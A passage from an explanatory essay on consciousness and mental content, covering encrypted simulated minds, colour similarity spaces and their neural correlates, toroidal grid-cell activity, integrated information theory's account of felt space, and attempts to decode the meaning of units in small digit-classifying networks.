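The first is that mind exceeds reality. Even someone who knew everything about reality, and had all its computing power, could not feasibly work out what the person believes. The second is that reality exceeds physics in computation. Whatever underlies our universe may be able to do calculations that no computer inside our universe can. Taylor compares this to Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulated world in which one could build computers. Our quantum computers could break codes that inhabitants of that world found secure.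 The third is that reality exceeds physics in information. Reality may contain facts that physics leaves out, perhaps about minds, from which the person's beliefs follow easily.

Strict physicalism, the view that only what physics describes exists, is false under the second and third possibilities. Taylor finds the first possibility the least intuitive and thinks the second has the fewest conceptual problems, though she says it would be dogmatic to be confident in either the second or third.

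### Where critics get off

People who doubt that computers can be conscious will reject the first step, so encryption raises no new problem for them. Searle attributes consciousness to the brain's biological causal powers, but Aaronson finds this unsatisfying because it does not say what those powers are. Aaronson explores a different condition, without claiming that it is correct, in which a conscious system must keep irreversibly amplifying microscopic events into lasting records. Under this condition, a simulation on an ordinary digital computer would not be conscious, because it can run without depending on such events. If a simulation did depend on them, the encryption might fail, because the events would be unencrypted and would leak information.

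Vanessa Kosoy accepts that programs can have experiences but denies that the encrypted one does. In a comment on Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption*, she applies a theory from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about which computations the physical universe carries out. On this theory, the universe is running a program if the universe's physical history would have been different had the program produced a different output. The person whose experience is in question must judge this from their own knowledge of physics and mathematics. An encrypted person without the key cannot predict how their behaviour would affect the computer's states, which look random to them. Kosoy infers that they should not expect to experience anything, unless perhaps they know the key or can find it by trying every possibility.

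Kosoy calls this an informal sketch. It has the strange consequence that two simulated people could behave alike in nearly every way, but only one might have experiences, because that person had memorised a long number. It also implies that nobody consciously wrote the papers about consciousness that Taylor's company ends up with.

A physicalist can accept all five steps and still deny that anything goes beyond physics. If someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes and publishes the product, it completely determines the primes, yet nobody knows a feasible way to find them with an ordinary computer. It would be odd to conclude that the primes are something beyond the number. J Bostock makes a related point in a comment on Taylor's essay. Bostock finds the first of her three possibilities the most intuitive and sees no reason why knowing a brain's physical state should make its contents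 easy to compute.

Taylor worries that the encrypted person is actually aware of these contents. If producing them takes an enormous calculation, that calculation must happen somewhere, and in her first possibility there is nowhere for it to happen. But the machine has already performed the calculation that the simulated brain needs, one addition or multiplication at a time. An outsider would need the enormous calculation to translate the machine's states into readable form, and Taylor doesn't show that the person's experience depends on that translation. Her premises therefore support a conclusion about what outsiders can find out, and the step from that conclusion to the claim that physicalism is false is much weaker.

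Many homomorphic schemes have a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data but not to decrypt it. One reader of Taylor's essay suggested that an outside observer could get around the problem by using this key to encrypt a simulation of their own brain and connecting the simulation to the encrypted mind. The encrypted observer could then examine that mind's states as if neither were encrypted.

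Aaronson describes a similar case, which he credits to Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails but no decryption key. She uploads her brain to a computer, destroying the original, encrypts the simulation with the public key and has it read the emails. If encrypted simulations are conscious, Alice now knows what the emails say. But she cannot tell anyone outside, because getting the answer out would take as long as breaking the encryption. Running the computation backwards would make her forget what she had read.

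This proposal shows that the contents can be read from inside the encryption, but it doesn't let an outside observer recover them. It also can't help settle whether encrypted minds exist, because it assumes that the encrypted observer is one. And if the public key has been lost along with the secret key, there may be no way to place the observer inside the encryption.

### One ciphertext with two readings

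An earlier argument uses the same kind of encryption to reach a very different conclusion. Wegloop and Vach (2020), in *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, remove the noise from the scheme, so that a bit *x* becomes *x* + *pq*. They then choose numbers that have one reading under the key 3 and another under the key 5:

| Encrypted number | Bit with key 3 | Bit with key 5 |
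|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 |

These cover every pair of bits, so a list of such numbers can hold any two files of the same length. Wegloop and Vach work through a small circuit that takes nine such numbers as input. The output is −1,223,600,000, which decrypts to 1 with key 3 and to 0 with key 5, the correct answer for each key's file. Wegloop and Vach also prove that the method works for any two different primes.

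Suppose the circuit simulates a person watching a video. In one file, someone asks "What is your name?", and in the other, a cat plays with yarn. If a simulation that behaves like a person also has that person's experiences, then the machine is experiencing the question according to the first key and the cat according to the second, even though it has run only once, on one list of numbers. Wegloop and Vach consider this a contradiction, unless the experience depends on how someone prepared the list. In that case, they say, nobody could know which of many identical lists would produce the intended experience. They conclude that a computer cannot simulate consciousness, although copying the brain's physical processes might still reproduce it.

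The contradiction disappears if one run can produce two experiences. Wegloop and Vach reject this reply because they think it leads to absurdity. If a computation creates every experience that someone can interpret it as simulating, then a shaken box of sand creates a great many experiences, because we can select grains whose positions happen to encode the input at the start and the output a little later.

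But the sand matches just one input and one output, much as Putnam's rock matches one run of a program, and a different input would require a new selection of grains. The keys 3 and 5, by contrast, give the right answer for every pair of files, because adding or multiplying two numbers also adds or multiplies their remainders, separately for each key. The machine is in effect running the circuit twice. Wegloop and Vach themselves observe that it could hold two video calls at once, and two callers who each get sensible answers would have good reason to think there were two simulations. More readings also require a larger range of numbers. A number must have at least 1,024 possible values to carry ten independent bits, so a machine cannot contain every possible mind without extra capacity.

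Even the toy scheme with noise has a second consistent reading, though this does not make the first any less correct. Without using the key, we can read every even number as 0 and every odd number as 1. Then 712, 508, their sum and their product are all 0, as "exclusive or" and "and" require, and this reading works for any other numbers too. But because *q* is random, the starting bits are also random under this reading, so the circuit simulates a brain that begins in a random state. The second reading fails for schemes that keep their numbers short by subtracting multiples of a public odd number.

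If digital minds are possible and the encryption is secure, content can therefore be determinate without being recoverable. The machine's operations would determine that the simulated person sees a red cup, even if the machine were also simulating somebody else, but no outsider could feasibly discover this. Neither assumption has been proved, though the argument needs digital minds only for content that somebody experiences. In another comment on Taylor's essay, Adele Lopez replaces the mind with a simulated robot that has sensors and draws simple conclusions from them. If the robot ran under encryption, it could register a wall on its left and turn right because of it, without anyone outside being able to tell.

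## Colour and space in the brain

Unlike a simulation running under encryption, a person can tell others how things seem to them. People with ordinary colour vision say that orange looks more like red than like blue, and a brain scanner can record how their visual cortex responds to the same three colours. Researchers can therefore compare the structure of an experience, as the person reports it, with the structure of the brain activity behind it. Many earlier studies of consciousness compared seeing a stimulus with missing it, or wakefulness with deep sleep. Those comparisons bear on whether someone is having an experience, but *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* points out that they leave out what the experience is like.

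### From similarity judgements to a quality space

A quality space is a map of experiences on which a greater distance means a greater perceived difference. To draw one for colour, experimenters show people two colours at a time and ask how different they look. Suppose someone gives red and orange a 2, red and blue a 6, and orange and blue a 7. A program then looks for positions for the three colours whose distances match these ratings. With three colours this is easy, since the ratings are the sides of a triangle. With dozens of colours there are thousands of ratings, which largely determine where each colour goes. Hues form a loop that runs from red through yellow, green and blue to purple and back to red, while lightness and vividness add two more dimensions.

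Representational similarity analysis compares a map like this with brain activity. Suppose two places in someone's visual cortex respond to red with the activation (3, 2), to orange with (3, 1) and to blue with (0, 5). The distance between the activations for red and orange is 1, between red and blue about 4.2, and between orange and blue 5. These distances increase almost linearly with the ratings of 2, 6 and 7, so their correlation is close to 1. A real study would need many more colours for such a correlation to be meaningful.

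Researchers can use the method without knowing what any particular neuron does. Rotating the activations doesn't change the result, but rescaling individual responses does, so researchers still have to decide how to scale their measurements. Newman's objection is that any collection has any structure under some relation. It has less force here because the experimenters choose the relation before they look at the brain, so the two lists might disagree.

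### Hue in the visual cortex

Brouwer and Heeger (2009), in *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, used a related method to find out which visual areas share the organisation of perceived colour. Five people viewed gratings in eight hues, each for a second and a half, while a scanner measured blood oxygen, an indirect sign of neural activity, in blocks of tissue three millimetres wide called voxels. The hues had the same lightness and were equally spaced around a circle in a standard colour space designed so that equal distances look like equal differences. To keep their gaze steady, the participants watched a stream of letters at the centre of the screen and pressed a button whenever a black K followed a white one.

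Brouwer and Heeger trained a decoder on all but one of the scanning runs and used it to identify the hues in the remaining run, where chance accuracy was 12.5 per cent. They also plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation to see whether similar hues produced similar activations.

| Visual area | Average accuracy for one participant | Accuracy with everyone's data combined | Hues in their perceived order? |
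|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 56% | 93% | No |
| V2 | 42% | 73% | Partly |
| V3 | 39% | 73% | Partly |
| V4 | 33% | 73% | Yes |
| VO1 | 27% | 48% | Yes, with one outlier |
| MT+ | 20% | 32% | No |

V1, the first part of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes, gave the best decoding. Its activations for each hue were very consistent from run to run, but hues with neighbouring groups of activations often looked quite different. In V4, further along the visual pathway, the groups overlapped more but formed a nearly perfect circle with the hues in the right order. A stronger source of variation might have hidden a similar circle in V1, so Brouwer and Heeger also searched other pairs of directions. The best pair they found in V1 separated the hues poorly and accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation, compared with about 11 per cent for the first pair.

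The difference also appeared when they tested hues that were missing from the training data. They used a second decoder, which treats each voxel's response as a mixture of six hue-sensitive channels and so can estimate hues between those it was trained on. It identified 81 per cent of the trained hues from V1 responses, but only 45 per cent of new ones. Its accuracy with V4 and VO1 responses was about the same for trained and new hues. The V1 activation for orange does not lie halfway between those for red and yellow, so knowing those two is less help in identifying orange.

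A likely reason is that V1 still organises colour much as the eye does. The retina has three types of cone cell, and the next stages of vision compare their outputs. Turquoise and lime green look fairly similar but affect different comparisons. Brouwer and Heeger simulated voxels that respond to such comparisons and reproduced several features of the V1 data, including that colours could be decoded accurately even though the responses did not follow their perceived order.

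A decoder can therefore extract information from activations whose structure does not match experience, because it needs only a reliable difference between them. A paint shop's stock numbers identify every tin, but if 4071 is a red and 4072 a green, someone who had only the numbers would get the wrong idea of which paints look alike. Similarly, an observer who can name the hue from V1 activity nearly every time could still misjudge which hues look alike from the structure of that activity.

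V1's lead in decoding may be partly due to the scanner's limited resolution. If neurons that prefer different hues are evenly mixed within each voxel, the voxel responds equally to all hues, and the decoder fails even though the area contains much information about hue. In monkeys, where researchers can image the surface of the cortex much more finely, *Representation of Cone-Opponent Color Space in Macaque Early Visual Cortices* reports that decoding improved from V1 to V2 to V4. Limited resolution is a less likely explanation for the difference in geometry, because if the V4 measurements had simply been clearer, the decoder should have done better there too.

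The match in V4 doesn't show that colour experience depends on V4. The five participants never judged the colours, so the comparison was with a standard colour space, not with how the hues looked to them while they searched for the letter K. Nobody changed the activity in V4 to see whether the colours then looked different.

### Matching people's colours without labels

Representational similarity analysis relies on labels. The experimenter knows which colours were on the screen, so the analysis can compare the red-blue distance in one list with the red-blue distance in the other. If we want to know whether red looks the same to two people, this assumes part of the answer.

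Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, removed the labels. For example, the earlier ratings were 2 for red and orange, 6 for red and blue, and 7 for orange and blue. A second person rates three colours that we know only as *x*, *y* and *z*, and gives *x* and *y* a 7, *x* and *z* a 6, and *y* and *z* a 2. The pair rated 2 must be red and orange, so *x* is blue. The pair rated 7 must be orange and blue, so *y* is orange and *z* is red.

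With 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ ways to pair them one to one, far too many to try. Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport searches for a good matching instead. It allows partial matches, so that Γ*ᵢₖ* is the share of colour *i* in the first person's space that goes to colour *k* in the second's. If *D* contains the first person's distances and *D*′ the second's, the method tries to minimise

Σ (*Dᵢⱼ* − *D*′*ₖₗ*)² Γ*ᵢₖ* Γ*ⱼₗ*,

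where the sum runs over all pairs of colours in both spaces. Each term is a penalty for matching two colours to a pair that is more or less similar than they are. In the example, the right matching has no penalty. Matching *x* to red, *y* to orange and *z* to blue would compare 7 with 2, 6 with 6 and 2 with 7, for squared errors of 25, 0 and 25.

Kawakita and colleagues collected ratings online from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who reported being colour-blind, most of them probably with a red-green deficiency. Nobody rated more than 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers built each quality space from the pooled ratings of 128 people. They then aligned the spaces of two groups, starting the search 200 times and keeping the matching with the lowest penalty. They used the labels only afterwards, to check the matching. They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups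 for each comparison.

| Groups compared | Correlation of distances in one example | Correct colour was the best match | Correct colour was among the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | – | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The bottom two rows are close, although a correlation of 0.66 would normally count as fairly similar. In simulations, Kawakita and colleagues found that pairs of structures with correlations of about 0.7 could align almost perfectly or no better than chance. The colour-blind groups' space had much the same overall shape as the typical one, but reds and greens lay close together, which was probably enough to lead the search to a wrong alignment. Representational similarity analysis alone would not have shown how much that difference matters.

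Kawakita and colleagues treat a match in structure as necessary, but not sufficient, for two people to have the same colour experiences. Their claim is weaker than that of *New Scientist*, which called the research "the strongest evidence yet" that people share the same colour experiences, according to IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. They also compared only groups, and averaging may hide differences between individuals. They estimate that aligning one person with another would take more than 4,000 ratings from each.

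Ratings may reflect what people know about colours as well as how colours look. Someone may call pink and red similar partly because they have learned that pink is a pale red. A language model can learn this from text. The same group found in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2024) that recent models' ratings align with those of people with typical vision, but the group doesn't conclude that the models see colours.

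### Could the colours be swapped?

*How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* describes a version of structuralism about experience with two tenets. The first goes further than using similarity as evidence, and holds that an experience of a certain red is the experience it is because of how similar it is to every other colour experience. The second is that the structure of experience corresponds systematically to part of the structure of neural activity. Holger Lyre has developed a view of this kind. If such a view is right, colour content is determinate without any history to fix it, so the duplicate created by lightning in Davidson's swamp thought experiment experiences red from its first moment. Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, defends the method of matching quality spaces to neural ones separately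 from these philosophical claims, so a researcher can use the method while rejecting the claims.

A structuralist must also say which mathematical relations belong to experience. Kleiner and Ludwig (2023), in *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?*, require something in the experience itself to correspond to the structure, and look for it by asking what changes when one experience replaces another. For example, any map of colours drawn with two coordinates has a point where both are zero, but we can move that point without describing a different experience. If green came to look more like red than orange does, however, the experience would have changed. Similarity between colours is therefore a better candidate for structure that belongs to experience than the position of the zero point.

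The main objection to structuralism predates the view. In the seventeenth century, John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one person the idea that a marigold produces in another, and that neither would ever find out. If hues formed a perfectly even circle, with red at 0°, yellow at 90°, green at 180° and blue at 270°, reflecting it could swap yellow and blue while leaving red and green in place. Every distance between hues would stay the same, since yellow and blue, for example, are both 90° from green. A person with reflected experiences would give the same ratings as everyone else and would have learned to call lemons "yellow". If such a person is possible, the relations between experiences do not fix what each experience is like.

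Eight evenly spaced hues on a circle can be rotated or reflected in sixteen ways that preserve the distances between them. Brouwer and Heeger therefore could not have identified red from the circle they found in V4 alone, and knew which point it was only because they had chosen the stimuli.

Structuralists reply that real colour space is asymmetrical. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so swapping them would put a light colour where a dark one belongs. A dark orange looks brown, which most people regard as a different colour, while a dark blue still looks blue. Someone with swapped colours should therefore judge some similarities between colours differently from other people, which an experimenter could detect.

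The alignment results support this reply only in part. If the 93 colours had formed a perfectly symmetric set, a reflected matching would have been as good as the correct one. The search usually came close to the correct one, so the set isn't symmetric. But an uneven choice of samples could produce the same result. If the experimenters sampled many greens and few reds from a perfectly even colour circle, there may be just one good matching, and the search would still pair an ordinary observer's red with a reflected observer's red, because the two observers give identical ratings. The reply depends on an asymmetry in how colours look, not merely in which ones the experimenters picked. The difference between vivid yellow and vivid blue is better evidence of such an asymmetry.

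An opponent can also imagine a creature whose colour space is perfectly even. The structuralist could add further relations, such as those between colours and sounds or emotions. Kawakita and colleagues expect that including more relations will characterise an experience more uniquely. But if a swap preserved every relation, including those in the brain, a structuralist would say that no difference remained, and the opponent would disagree. No rating experiment could settle this, since both sides predict the same ratings.

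### A torus in the rat brain

Researchers can also recognise a shape in brain activity without comparing it with a report. Grid cells, which are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, respond to an animal's position. Each cell fires at many places, which form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Cells in the same module have patterns with the same spacing and orientation, but the patterns are shifted relative to each other.

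If a rat walks one spacing along either of two directions in the pattern, every cell in the module returns to its earlier firing rate. The module's possible activations should therefore form a sheet that joins up with itself in both directions, like a video game screen where a character who leaves on the right reappears on the left, and one who leaves at the top reappears at the bottom. Joining both pairs of edges gives a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Some theorists had predicted that the connections among grid cells confine their activity to such a surface.

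Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, tested this in three rats, using probes that record hundreds of cells at once. They identified six modules, each with 66 to 189 grid cells. At any moment, the firing rates of a module's cells define a point in a space with one dimension per cell. The researchers reduced this space to six dimensions, selected 1,200 representative points and analysed the shape they formed.

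Their method, persistent cohomology, places a tiny ball around each point and grows them all at the same rate. If the points lie on a ring, neighbouring balls soon join up around a hole, which closes only when the balls are large. Holes caused by noise tend to close quickly. A torus should show one connected piece, two separate loops and one enclosed cavity, all long-lasting. A hollow sphere would have the piece and the cavity but no loops. All six modules showed the torus pattern while the rats searched an open box for food. The features lasted longer than any in 1,000 control versions, in which the researchers shifted each cell's spikes in time by a random amount.

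The torus also appeared during sleep, in five of the six modules in REM sleep and four in slow-wave sleep. A fifth appeared in slow-wave sleep when Gardner and colleagues analysed only the cells that fire in bursts. Individual cells were active at about the same places on the torus as when the rat was awake. Maps of their activity in the open box had average correlations of 0.80 and 0.83 with maps from the two kinds of sleep, compared with about 0.01 for shuffled maps. A sleeping rat isn't moving through a room, so its surroundings could not have produced this pattern. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the connections within the network maintain it.

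An observer without access to the rat's behaviour could not have carried out the whole study. The researchers used the rat's position to pick out the grid cells and sort them into modules, and its head direction to exclude cells that also responded to head direction. They also discarded waking moments when the rat was moving slower than 2.5 centimetres per second. But they computed the holes from the spikes alone, so the shape could be recovered from neural activity once somebody had chosen the right cells.

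A torus is also highly symmetric, so it has the same problem as the hue circle. Its two coordinates can start anywhere and run in either direction. Gardner and colleagues used the rat's movements in the open box to align them across modules and conditions. Someone with only the sleep recordings could find the torus but not tell which point on it corresponds to the corner by the door.

Even the shape of the activity could mislead an observer who assumed that it matched the shape of whatever the activity represents. That observer would conclude that the rat lives on a doughnut-shaped surface, although the floor of the box does not loop round. One module gives the same activation at many places, and several modules with different spacings together narrow down where the rat is. A system can evidently represent a space without sharing its overall shape.

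*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* reports a torus in mice that ran on a wheel along a virtual track with their heads held still. The two-dimensional structure was present even though the task had only one dimension. In *Toroidal topology of grid-cell activity precedes spatial navigation during development*, Guardamagna, Hermansen and colleagues (2026) found tori in ten-day-old rat pups, whose eyes and ears had not opened and which could not yet walk properly. The pups began exploring at about 15 days, and over the following week the pattern gradually lined up with landmarks.

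The pups are a problem for the view that structure alone determines content. At ten days old, the relations among their cells already form a torus, but no point on it yet corresponds to a place in the world. If a state is about whatever reliably causes it, these states aren't about places yet. Someone who ties content to evolved function could say that the cells already have the function of representing places but don't yet perform it. The recordings don't settle which answer is right, but they show that internal structure can develop before it is connected to the outside world.

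Spatial firing patterns can persist without the torus, much as decoding and geometry can separate for colour. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) shifted the recorded spikes slightly in time. Shifts of about a tenth of a second had little effect. Longer shifts, up to half a second, destroyed the torus but left the individual cells' triangular patterns almost intact. A rat doesn't get far in half a second, so each cell still seems to fire in the right places, but the cells no longer fire together in the right combinations. The torus depends on that timing, and according to di Sarra and colleagues, brain rhythms play an important part in it.

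### Why space feels extended

The grid cell studies did not examine what space feels like to a rat. Haun and Tononi (2019) address this question for people in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, using integrated information theory. The theory identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects within a physical system. They start with space because they think people can examine it by introspection more easily than colour or pain.

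A blank wall looks spread out. Haun and Tononi describe this as an experience of countless spots, large and small, related in three ways. Spots can partly overlap (connection), connected spots combine into larger ones (fusion), and larger spots contain smaller ones (inclusion). *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity* adds that every spot overlaps itself. On this account, the wall would not look extended if any of these relations were missing.

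The next step is to look for the same relations in the brain. The theory does this by measuring how far the present state of a unit, or a group of units, narrows down the system's previous and next states. A group counts separately only if it does this in a way that its parts do not on their own. Suppose five units, A to E, stand in a row, and each affects itself and its immediate neighbours. In a much simplified version of the theory, B constrains A, B and C, while C constrains B, C and D. The two ranges overlap, as connected spots do. B and C together constrain everything from A to D, a range that includes both smaller ones. A sheet of units connected in this way has such relations everywhere. Parts of the visual cortex seem to be wired like this, so the theory proposes them as the basis of felt space. These lattices of neurons are unrelated to grid cells, despite the similar name.

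On this view, the content of an experience depends on the connections between units and what the units could do, as well as on their activations. A silent neuron still contributes, because its silence makes some earlier and later states of its neighbours more likely than others. This is how the theory explains why a dark, empty visual field can look spacious when few neurons are firing. A disabled neuron contributes nothing, even if the recorded activity is the same. The theory therefore accepts that blocking an idle connection can change a person's experience, which Maudlin presented as absurd.

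*Of maps and grids* tests the idea on two model circuits that turn an eye towards a bright dot. One is a lattice with connections between neighbouring units, and the other lacks these connections. They do this equally well, and the standard tools of neuroscience can fully explain how. According to integrated information theory, only the lattice has the overlapping causes and effects that correspond to extended space.

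This result makes the theory hard to test. Two circuits that behave identically would produce identical reports, so a report of extended space from the lattice would be no better evidence than the same report from the other circuit. Someone who explains experience by its function will conclude that the sideways connections are irrelevant. A defender of the theory can answer that people know their own experience is extended and that a theory of consciousness must start from that fact.

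The row of units has the same overlaps when we read it from E to A, so the row alone cannot explain why something appears on the left rather than the right. This may be less troubling than a swap of yellow and blue, since left and right plausibly differ only in their relations to other things, such as the body. But for the theory to work, those relations would have to exist somewhere in the wider network.

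Differences in wiring within one person's brain allow a more direct test. Each eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, and the part of the visual cortex that corresponds to it is wired differently from the cortex around it. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, published in January 2026, proposes comparing how people perceive distances across the blind spot and elsewhere. Less cortex corresponds to this region, so integrated information theory can be taken to predict that people experience less space there. The protocol contrasts this with predictive processing, the view that people experience the brain's best guess about the causes of its input. On that view, distances across the blind spot might look normal, because the brain could have corrected its guesses through years of looking around. If the distances do look shorter,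 the reason could simply be that fewer neurons measure distance less accurately.

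## A digit classifier with its neurons scrambled

If connections determine content, as integrated information theory holds for the experience of space, someone who knows a network's wiring might be able to work out what its units stand for. Francesco Lässig (2025) tried this on small networks that recognise handwritten digits in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*.

Lässig's argument starts from computer files, where the same string of bits can be a picture or a sound, depending on the program that opens it. He holds that experience cannot work this way. If a brain state is an experience of a red square, reading it differently cannot make it an experience of a green triangle. He concludes that a conscious representation has to be unambiguous, so that the state itself determines how to read it.

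Lässig assumes that experience depends only on what is inside the head. He admits that this is controversial, and an externalist might dispute it. He also presents unambiguous representation as necessary for consciousness but probably not sufficient, so a digit classifier could have unambiguous representations without experiencing anything.

He measures ambiguity as the conditional entropy *H*(*I* | *R*), the uncertainty about the interpretation *I* that remains once we know the representation *R*. If ten interpretations are equally likely, the ambiguity is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If only one is possible, it is zero. Ambiguity in this sense doesn't depend on how hard the interpretation is to find, so it could be close to zero even for an encrypted mind. An experiment has to use an actual decoder, so successful decoding can show that ambiguity is low, but a decoder's failure doesn't show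 that it is high.

### Putting the labels back

The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Each of Lässig's networks has one input neuron per pixel, two hidden layers of 50 units and ten output neurons, one for each digit. He trained 1,000 networks in the standard way and 1,000 with dropout, and left another 1,000 untrained. Dropout switches off a random selection of the hidden units, here 20 per cent, at each training step so that the network can't rely heavily on any one of them. The two trained groups recognised digits almost equally well.

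Each of the ten output neurons has 50 incoming weights. Lässig shuffled the neurons and calculated the cosine similarity between the weights of each pair, which is 1 if the two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, the similarity of (1, 2) and (2, 1) is (1 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. This gave him a ten-by-ten table of similarities with no labels.

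To recover the labels, he averaged the tables of five networks whose neurons he had already identified. He then tried all 3,628,800 orders of the ten neurons in a shuffled table and kept the one with the smallest total squared difference from that average. He did this for ten test networks from each group. He also trained a small transformer on the tables of 800 networks to identify one neuron at a time, and tested it on 200 others.

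| | Untrained | Standard training | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output neurons identified by matching | 12% | 38.3% | 100% |
| Output neurons identified by the trained decoder | 10% | 25% | 75% |
| Distance of input pixels from the centre (*R*²) | About 0 | 0.844 | 0.695 |

Chance is 10 per cent in the first two rows. Lässig suggests that dropout spreads each digit over many hidden units, so that similar digits have to share features and end up with similar weights. Matching also worked well when the test networks had different hidden layers from the reference networks.

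The trained decoder did much worse when it had only the similarities between the neuron in question and the other nine, without the similarities among those nine. With only two neurons, the table contains just one informative number, the similarity between them. Swapping the neurons leaves that number unchanged, the same problem as with the even hue circle, so matching was right half the time, no better than guessing. As Lässig added neurons, accuracy rose further above chance, reaching ten times chance with all ten.

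For the input neurons, Lässig gave a decoder the similarities between their outgoing weights. The third row shows how much of the variation in the pixels' distance from the centre the decoder explained, where 1 would be perfect. Standard training gave the better result here, and Lässig doesn't know why. The decoder predicted only this distance, so it could not tell a pixel on the left from one on the right. Part of its success may be specific to MNIST, whose digits sit in the middle of the image. The edges are almost always blank, so training has little information to shape the outer pixels' weights.

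### What 38.3 per cent accuracy says about ambiguity

Lässig converts accuracy into ambiguity with Fano's inequality. Suppose we have a decoder's guess and want to know the true digit. We need to find out whether the guess is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other nine digits is correct. With an accuracy of *A*, this takes on average at most

−*A* log₂ *A* − (1 − *A*) log₂ (1 − *A*) + (1 − *A*) log₂ 9 bits.

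The first two terms cover whether the guess is right, and the last covers the choice among the nine other digits when it is wrong. For *A* = 0.383, the total is 0.960 + 0.617 × 3.170 = 2.916 bits. The ambiguity before the guess was 3.322 bits, so the decoder has removed at least 1 − 2.916/3.322 = 0.122 of it. This guaranteed reduction is only about 12 per cent, even though the accuracy is nearly four times chance.

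For the dropout networks, the formula gives a reduction of 1, which would mean no ambiguity. That figure comes from ten test networks. If matching failed for one dropout network in five, all ten would still be matched correctly about 11 per cent of the time.

The corresponding scores for the pixels are harder to interpret. Lässig measures the distance in standard deviations and turns the *R*² of 0.844 into a reduction of 0.654 by dividing the information gained by the distance's entropy. But the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on the unit. One standard deviation is about four pixels here, so measuring in pixels lowers the same decoder's score to roughly 0.33.

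### Content or consistent geometry?

The argument about the red square concerns a momentary state, but the experiment uses weights, which stay the same whichever digit the network is processing. By matching, an observer can identify the output neuron that stands for seven. To know that the network is now classifying an image as a seven, the observer must also see that this neuron has the strongest activation. At best, the activations and weights together determine the interpretation. Lässig treats the weights as a stand-in for correlations in activity, which he thinks may be more relevant to consciousness.

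The stand-in is imperfect, because networks that compute the same thing can have different similarities between their weights. In a network with ReLU units, we can multiply one hidden unit's activation by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100. Two output neurons with weights (1, 2) and (2, 1) would then have weights (0.01, 2) and (0.02, 1). Their cosine similarity rises from 0.8 to almost 1, but every output stays the same. Enough changes like this could make the matching fail on a network that still classifies every image as before. It would be strange to conclude that its neurons no longer stand for the same digits. Correlations between the output neurons' responses would not change, so they are a better candidate for the relation that matters.

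This freedom may also help to explain why two training methods can produce equal accuracy but different geometry. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied networks whose last step is linear. As with rotation, the final weights can undo any reversible linear change to the features that enter this step. All these versions of the features can perform the task equally well, so which one a network learns depends on how training starts and proceeds. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to reproduce their inputs and compared 48 pairs of runs at each of several training-set sizes. Without any penalty on the weights, the distances between inputs didn't match closely in any pair at any size. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, they matched reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. Shi and colleagues didn't test dropout, but it might have a similar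 effect on Lässig's networks.

Another problem is that the label "seven" comes from Lässig, who labelled the reference networks. Matching shows that a neuron is related to the other nine in the same way as the "seven" neurons in those networks are related to theirs. The table contains no facts about numbers, such as that seven is one more than six. Networks trained on ten invented letters could produce the same table if the letters resembled each other in the same way as the digits do.

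Lässig anticipates the complaint that his method is itself an external decoder. He replies that it discovers structure already in the networks, whereas a file format imposes a convention. This is a good answer to anyone who compares the method with the made-up table for Putnam's rock. Newman's objection also has little force here, because Lässig fixed the relation and the reference in advance, and the match failed for the untrained networks.

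But the result shows consistency between networks, which is different from intrinsic content. A network trained without dropout could have a table in which every neuron has a unique place and still not resemble the average of five other networks. Matching would then fail because the networks differ from each other, even though this network's own structure is unambiguous. A person's experience of red presumably doesn't become less definite if other people's brains are organised differently. Also, the "seven" neuron in a standard network responds to sevens about as reliably as its counterpart in a dropout network, so anyone who ties content to causes or function will say that both are about sevens to the same degree. The difference between 38 and 100 per cent seems to reflect how well someone with other networks to compare can recover the content.

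The observer also knows in advance that the answer is one of ten digits. Lässig acknowledges that he measured *H*(*I* | *R*, *C*), where *C* is the context, including the dataset and the kind of network. He expects a decoder trained on many kinds of network could infer the context. As evidence, he trained a classifier to tell from the output weights whether a network had learned digits or items of clothing, and it was right for 99.8 per cent of dropout networks and 84.3 per cent of standard ones. But the classifier only had to choose between two known options. Without a list of possible interpretations, it isn't clear what *H*(*I* | *R*) would be, because the formula requires a probability for each one.

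### Translating between text models without examples

A similar test on larger models uses activations. An embedding model turns a text into a single vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Two such models usually give the same text unrelated vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, which translates one model's vectors into another's. They trained it on a million embeddings from each of two models. The two sets came from different texts, so the training data contained no examples of a correct translation.

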